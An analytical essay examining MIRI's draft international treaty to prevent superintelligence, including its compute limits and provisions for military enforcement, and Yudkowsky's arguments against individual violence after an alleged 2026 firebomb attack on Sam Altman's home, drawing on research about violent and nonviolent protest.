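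In *Only Law Can Prevent Extinction*, Yudkowsky replied that some people in the 1940s and 1950s thought only a world dictatorship could stop nuclear weapons from spreading to every country. Governments slowed the spread for decades without one, and ordinary people do not take daily orders from the International Atomic Energy Agency. He wrote that for almost everyone, a rule against spending billions of dollars on smuggled chips and an illegal data centre would add very little to the list of things they mustn't do.

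This is a good answer to the claim that control requires tyranny, but it is less reassuring about whether control would work. Humanity has survived nine countries having nuclear weapons, but Yudkowsky thinks a single illegal superintelligence would kill everyone. So a ban on superintelligence would need to be much tighter than the one on nuclear weapons, and would probably be more intrusive as a result.

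*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), a draft treaty from MIRI's technical governance team, gives some idea of how intrusive such controls would be. It would control AI mainly through its chips, because so few companies can make them. Nvidia designs most AI chips, Taiwan's TSMC makes most of the advanced ones, and only the Dutch firm ASML makes a machine the process requires. The treaty would prohibit any training run above 10²⁴ floating-point operations, the basic steps of computer arithmetic. That is less than a tenth of what OpenAI used for GPT-4. Any cluster more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips would have to move into a monitored facility. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) compares a cluster of that size to what a well-funded university lab might have.

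These limits don't cover household computers, so Haldar's prediction goes too far. But 16 H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, far below Yudkowsky's billions. The treaty would also require governments to stop anyone from funding, teaching or publishing prohibited research, which could include more efficient ways to train general-purpose AI. The closest precedent that Scher and colleagues cite is the American "born secret" doctrine, which makes some information about nuclear weapons secret from the moment somebody thinks of it. They acknowledge that their agreement carries some risk of authoritarianism but believe the risk is lower than on the present course.

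### How MIRI's treaty words enforcement

MIRI had put an earlier version of the treaty on the website of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. MIRI's *A Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations* says that members of Congress were among those who had asked for concrete proposals. Article XII, "Protective Actions", is the counterpart to Yudkowsky's sentence about the airstrike. It allows a member state to act on credible evidence that any state or other actor, inside or outside the treaty, is trying to build superintelligence or is about to. Permitted actions include sabotage by hacking, seizing chips, and "military actions to disable or destroy AI hardware".

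Such actions must be "necessary and proportionate" and a last resort. Except in emergencies, states must first try measures such as sanctions, visa bans and an appeal to the UN Security Council. A state that uses force must explain publicly what it is attacking, why, and what would make it stop. It may not use the treaty as a pretext to seize territory or change a regime, and it must limit harm to civilians "wherever practical, subject to mission requirements".

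The title of Article XII, "Protective Actions", is euphemistic, but the text is frank, and Scher and colleagues mention "narrowly targeted airstrikes" in their notes. They explain that treaties often leave such threats implicit, and that they spelled theirs out because deterrence works better when everyone understands it, which was also Yudkowsky's reason. Unlike him, they don't mention the risk of nuclear retaliation in Article XII. Their precedents include the bombing of Iraq in 1998, the Stuxnet cyberattack on Iran's uranium centrifuges, and the Israeli and American airstrikes on Iranian nuclear sites in June 2025. None of those targets had nuclear weapons. When North Korea tested a nuclear bomb in 2006, the Security Council imposed sanctions, which did not stop its programme.

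The safeguards would make force more predictable than in Yudkowsky's 2023 outline, but they depend heavily on the two strongest members. A state can strike on its own judgement, and an Executive Council reviews the decision afterwards. The council would at first consist of the United States and China and would decide by consensus, so either could presumably block a finding against itself. MIRI's earlier text, *Article XII*, also required the council to report to a conference of all members, but the November 2025 version omits this requirement.

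A country leaving the treaty would have to give twelve months' notice and hand over or disable its large chip clusters. Even after it left, other states could attack it if it tried to build superintelligence. Members also agree not to treat a strike that follows the treaty's rules as an act of aggression, but countries that never joined have not agreed to this.

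## Why does he reject violence by individuals, and does his argument hold?

Yudkowsky had defended airstrikes by arguing that states would carry them out under known rules. In April 2026 he had to respond to an attack that no state had authorized.

Early on 10 April someone threw a firebomb at the San Francisco home of Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive. It set a gate alight and hurt nobody. Police soon arrested Daniel Moreno-Gama, a 20-year-old from Texas, at OpenAI's headquarters. According to *Criminal Complaint*, by the FBI agent Villalobos (2026), Moreno-Gama was carrying a document he had apparently written. One part discussed "our impending extinction", and another named AI executives and investors. The writer said that if he was going to urge others to kill, he must "lead by example".

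Prosecutors allege that he travelled to San Francisco to kill Altman. In a press release, *Texas Man Faces Multiple Federal Charges Related To Attack On AI Company* (2026), the U.S. Attorney said his office would treat the attack as domestic terrorism if the evidence showed an attempt to change public policy or coerce officials. His public defender, however, called the case "a property crime at best", according to Bloomberg Government's *Sam Altman Attacker Had Mental Health Crisis, Defense Says* (2026). In May he pleaded not guilty in state court to attempted murder and attempted arson (Associated Press, 2026). In June, Maxwell's *Police Search For Potential Co-Conspirator In OpenAI Firebomb Attack* (2026) reported that police were looking for a woman who might have helped him. In July, with the charges still unproven, his lawyer said he had been suffering from acute psychosis, according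 to ABC7 San Francisco's *Man accused of throwing Molotov cocktail at OpenAI CEO's SF home appears* (2026), and a judge set a preliminary hearing for 19 August.

PauseAI and Stop AI, two protest groups that want to halt AI development, condemned the attack. In November 2025, OpenAI had locked down its San Francisco offices over fears that Sam Kirchner, a co-founder of Stop AI, had given up on nonviolence and might harm AI company staff.

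### Why an attack would not stop AI

In *Only Law Can Prevent Extinction*, Yudkowsky argued that unlawful violence can't prevent extinction, however desperate the person who commits it. His first premise is that a ban has to work everywhere. If only Iceland allowed large data centres, a superintelligence built there would still kill people in cities that had none. He had told the backers of a proposed American ban on new data centres much the same thing, and they later added a provision against exporting GPUs to countries without similar rules. He thought his advice might have influenced the change.

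His second premise is that the people and companies building AI are replaceable. If Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, tried to close it, Google would fire him and appoint someone else. If Google's founders shut down its AI research, the researchers would move to other companies. If a government ruined one AI company, its rivals would buy the chips it no longer needed, since Nvidia already sells all it can make. And if the researcher who was about to make the next discovery died in an accident, somebody else would make a different discovery a few months later.

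Yudkowsky wrote that if 5% of AI research were shut down, everyone would still die, only slightly later. The delay would be less than 5%, because research doesn't speed up in proportion to the number of researchers. In many other causes, partial success helps. Campaigners who stop one coal-fired power station, for example, leave the world slightly cooler than it would have been.

### Is a delay worth nothing?

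A delay has some value even if everyone dies at the end of it. A one-year delay would give eight billion people another year of life, and governments could use the time to agree on a ban. Yudkowsky thought a six-month pause was better than none. So he can't dismiss violence merely because it wouldn't save the world. He also needs to show that violence would gain very little time, or that it would do more harm than the time is worth.

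Judging by some invented numbers, he can. Suppose superintelligence is ten years away and the speed of research depends on the square root of the number of researchers. Losing 5% of the researchers would then delay superintelligence by about three months. Suppose also that governments have a 10% chance of agreeing on an effective ban, spread evenly over the ten years. Three more months would add about a quarter of a percentage point to that chance. But if the loss came from an attack that made governments less willing to listen, a fall in their chance of agreeing from 10% to 9.7% would cancel the gain. An attack on one executive would also remove far less than 5% of the world's AI research.

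OpenAI's board dismissed Altman in November 2023, which was a rough test of how replaceable he is. More than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to follow him to Microsoft, and he was back within five days. He clearly mattered a great deal to the company, but those employees were threatening to continue the same work elsewhere, as Yudkowsky would have predicted.

Commenters under the essay suggested another motive, that the attacker hoped to scare the whole industry. The list of names in the document fits this motive better than a plan to remove one man. The objection that executives are replaceable is weaker here, because fear might put off their replacements too. Yudkowsky's point about geography is a better reply. In 1830 English farm labourers smashed threshing machines, and economic historians have found that the machines spread more slowly in the counties where this happened. A labourer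 there could keep his winter work even if farmers in the next county used machines. But stopping work on superintelligence in one country wouldn't protect the people there if another country built it. Intimidation would have to work in every country capable of building it, including those whose governments would respond by guarding the work more closely.

The futility argument also counts against peaceful local action. Yudkowsky accepts this. He says that banning data centres in one state won't prevent extinction, and that AI researchers are right that others would replace them if they quit. Futility alone therefore can't explain why firebombing is worse than resigning, and the explanation has to include the harm to the victim and the damage to the cause.

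### The puppies

Some people say that anyone who truly believed in AI doom would be violent. Yudkowsky responded by asking how sure a parent must be that their child has terminal cancer before they start killing puppies. His answer was that it doesn't matter how sure they are, because "killing puppies doesn't cure cancer". The people he was answering treat violence as a measure of how strongly someone believes in doom, but the strength of that belief doesn't determine whether violence would help.

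One commenter objected that the puppy comparison would not persuade anyone tempted to attack Altman. Puppies have nothing to do with cancer, while Altman has some influence on AI, and an attacker may think that removing him would gain time. The commenter suggested comparing the attacker to someone who bombs nuclear power stations to end cancer. This comparison is fairer because radiation can cause cancer, and the bomber has only misjudged how much difference the bombing would make. The puppy comparison rebuts the claim that desperation must lead to violence, but the argument about replacements is needed to answer someone who believes that one executive drives the race.

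Another commenter thought the attacker might have wanted to prove his conviction, which fits the phrase "lead by example". An attack shows that someone is serious but not that they are right, and it makes them and their allies look dangerous. In September 2025, Guido Reichstadter showed that he was serious about AI risk without threatening anyone, by going on hunger strike outside Anthropic's offices.

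### Do nonviolent movements succeed more often?

Yudkowsky wrote that "statistics show" movements with nonviolent doctrines are more successful, especially in countries with functioning police. He didn't name a study. The best-known evidence comes from Erica Chenoweth and Maria Stephan, who compared 323 campaigns from 1900 to 2006 in *Why Civil Resistance Works* (2011). The campaigns aimed to overthrow a government, expel an occupier or secede. About 53% of the mainly nonviolent ones succeeded, compared with 26% of the violent ones. In a 2020 article, Chenoweth reported that both rates had fallen since 2010, to under 34% for nonviolent campaigns and 8% for violent ones.

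This supports his general claim, with some caveats. Groups may be more likely to take up arms where peaceful protest has little chance of working, which would make violence look less effective than it is. Many campaigns counted as nonviolent also had some rioting on their fringes. And most of the campaigns were against dictatorships or foreign rule, so the figures are weak evidence about countries with functioning police.

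Omar Wasow's 2020 study of Black-led protests in the United States between 1960 and 1972 is closer to that case. He found that the Democratic share of the presidential vote rose by 1.6 to 2.5 percentage points in counties near nonviolent protests. He used rainfall to estimate the effect of the riots that followed Martin Luther King's assassination in April 1968, because rain keeps people off the streets but shouldn't otherwise change how they vote months later. He concluded that violent protests moved white voters towards the Republicans by 1.5 to 7.9 points, probably enough to decide that year's election. But violence doesn't always produce a backlash. Ryan Enos, Aaron Kaufman and Melissa Sands (2019) found that support for spending on public schools rose among people who lived near the 1992 Los Angeles riot.

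A commenter who had reviewed the research on protests was 90% confident that peaceful protest works, 80% confident that violent protest doesn't, and only 40% confident that violence backfires. Part of the evidence was a meta-analysis by Orazani and colleagues (2021) of experiments in which people read news reports about protests. Nonviolent protest raised support for the cause by a quarter of a standard deviation, while violent protest lowered it by 0.04 standard deviations, which is statistically indistinguishable from no effect. The experiments fit the view that violence wastes a chance to gain support better than they fit Yudkowsky's view that it harms the cause.

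Another commenter criticised the whole literature, arguing that researchers would struggle to publish a paper showing that violence works, and that violent groups that win can intimidate people into not calling them violent. Both biases are possible, but the second matters less for large armed campaigns, because a civil war is hard to hide.

### From movements to lone attackers

Chenoweth and Stephan attribute much of the success of nonviolent campaigns to their size, because large crowds bring in people from all parts of society and make soldiers and officials more likely to change sides. A lone attacker has neither a crowd nor the organisation and territory that help some rebel armies win. So the success rate of violent campaigns probably overstates a lone attacker's chances.

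Max Abrahms's 2006 study of terrorism is somewhat closer. He examined 28 groups with 42 political aims between them and found that they had achieved three, or 7%. All three successes belonged to groups that mostly attacked military targets. Abrahms argued that when a group attacks civilians, people conclude that it wants to destroy them and see no point in making concessions. An attack on an executive's home could similarly lead people to think that a movement wants to destroy them when it only wants a treaty. But Abrahms studied organisations that fought for years, not individuals.

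The evidence on violence by individuals consists mostly of single cases. Ted Kaczynski, the Unabomber, killed three people and injured 23 between 1978 and 1995 in a campaign against modern technology. He got national newspapers to publish his manifesto but did not noticeably slow computing or genetics. After a gunman killed Brian Thompson, the head of the insurer UnitedHealthcare, in December 2024, the company named a successor within two months. The public reaction was less uniform than Yudkowsky's account suggests. In an Emerson College poll that month, 68% of American voters called the killing unacceptable, but 41% of those under 30 called it acceptable.

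These cases are better evidence for Yudkowsky's claim that executives are replaceable than for his claim that violence always reduces public sympathy for a cause. But violence is more likely to hurt a campaign for a treaty, because a treaty needs governments to agree, and officials who might be attacked next have good reason to keep their distance from the attacker's cause.

Some accelerationists, people who want AI developed as fast as possible, had taunted their opponents online for not being violent. Yudkowsky also took this as evidence that violence would not slow AI down, since accelerationists who expected it to would be afraid to provoke it. This may be good advice for an angry young reader, but it is weak evidence, because someone who says "you would be violent if you really believed this" may only be accusing the other side of insincerity, without having thought about what would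 happen if anyone acted on the taunt.

### Futility and principle

Yudkowsky explained that he relied so much on futility because "It would not work" is an answer to everybody, while some readers would be unconvinced by the reply that people who fear extinction may also be good people with morals. That makes sense when the audience might include somebody considering an attack. But the argument depends on facts that could change, and someone who believed they had found the one irreplaceable researcher could reject it.

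People on Twitter asked whether he meant that terrorism would be worth it if it worked. He replied that he hadn't said that, and linked to his 2008 essay "Ends Don't Justify Means (Among Humans)". The essay covers that case, because someone convinced that violence would work against their particular target is in the position it describes, where feeling certain is poor evidence of being right.

He had been even firmer in December 2007, when he wrote in "Uncritical Supercriticality", "Bad argument gets counterargument. Does not get bullet." He called this one of the very few rules of rationality with no exceptions. But the rule is about violence over what people say, and the complaint against Altman is about what his company builds. He had allowed rare exceptions for harmful acts in general.

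*Only Law Can Prevent Extinction* distinguishes lawful force from unlawful violence. This distinction doesn't depend on whether violence works, so it would still count against an attack that slowed AI down. Yudkowsky applies it to Sam Altman, who he says should fear no force except the state's, "nor fire in the night". Yudkowsky ends by hoping to save everyone, "Sam Altman too."

Readers who wanted Yudkowsky to say plainly that attempted murder is evil could fairly complain about emphasis, since he gives the moral objection much less space in the essay than the practical one. But he does make both. The practical argument can persuade someone with no scruples, while the moral one is for someone who thinks they have found a plan that would succeed. If the defence is right about Moreno-Gama's psychosis, neither argument may have been able to persuade him.

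### Do warnings of doom cause violence?

Some critics argued that belief in near-certain extinction logically leads to violence. Yudkowsky mocked those who concluded that the belief must therefore be false, because in his view a claim can be true even if people could use it to justify an attack. He also compared AI to nuclear weapons. In 1945 many people feared that if every country had the bomb, a nuclear war would follow. They worked for international controls rather than attacking the owners of uranium mines to show how worried they were, because attacks would not have stopped the bomb from spreading.

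The charge that warnings cause violence, even if they don't logically imply it, is harder to dismiss. People who make it sometimes speak of "stochastic terrorism", speech that makes an attack by some unknown person statistically more likely. The document that Villalobos described suggests that its writer took warnings of extinction seriously, but it can't show what he would have done without them. People can also turn to violence over AI without being warned of extinction. Four days before the attack on Altman's home, someone fired 13 shots into the house of Ron Gibson, an Indianapolis councillor who had supported a data centre, and left a note reading "No Data Centers".

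In "Death With Dignity", Yudkowsky has an imagined questioner ask whether it is unwise to speak plainly when fools may be driven to desperation. He answers that he spent years trying not to panic people, and that it worked no better than anything else he tried. The April Fool's framing lets panicky readers treat the post as a joke, but it doesn't help with a reader who believes him and wants to do something drastic.

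He gave a more substantial reply in 2026. He accepted that leaders of a movement have a duty to ask their followers to behave, and said its leaders were doing so. But he did not think anyone could expect them to succeed every time, given how common mental illness is. He also argued that society should not let what "any madman" might do decide what everyone else may discuss, especially when the subject is a threat to everyone's life. He applied the same standard to his opponents, defending their right to tell the public that fear of extinction justifies violence, even though this might also push an unstable person into an attack.

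This is a good defence of warning people, but it doesn't settle how to warn them. A warning is more likely to lead to violence if the person who hears it also believes that no lawful response is left. In 2022 Yudkowsky told his readers to keep their ethics, but gave them nothing lawful to do that he expected to work. In 2026 his forecast was no milder, but he gave them a lawful option, campaigning for a treaty, and told them that politicians had turned out to be more sensible than he had expected.
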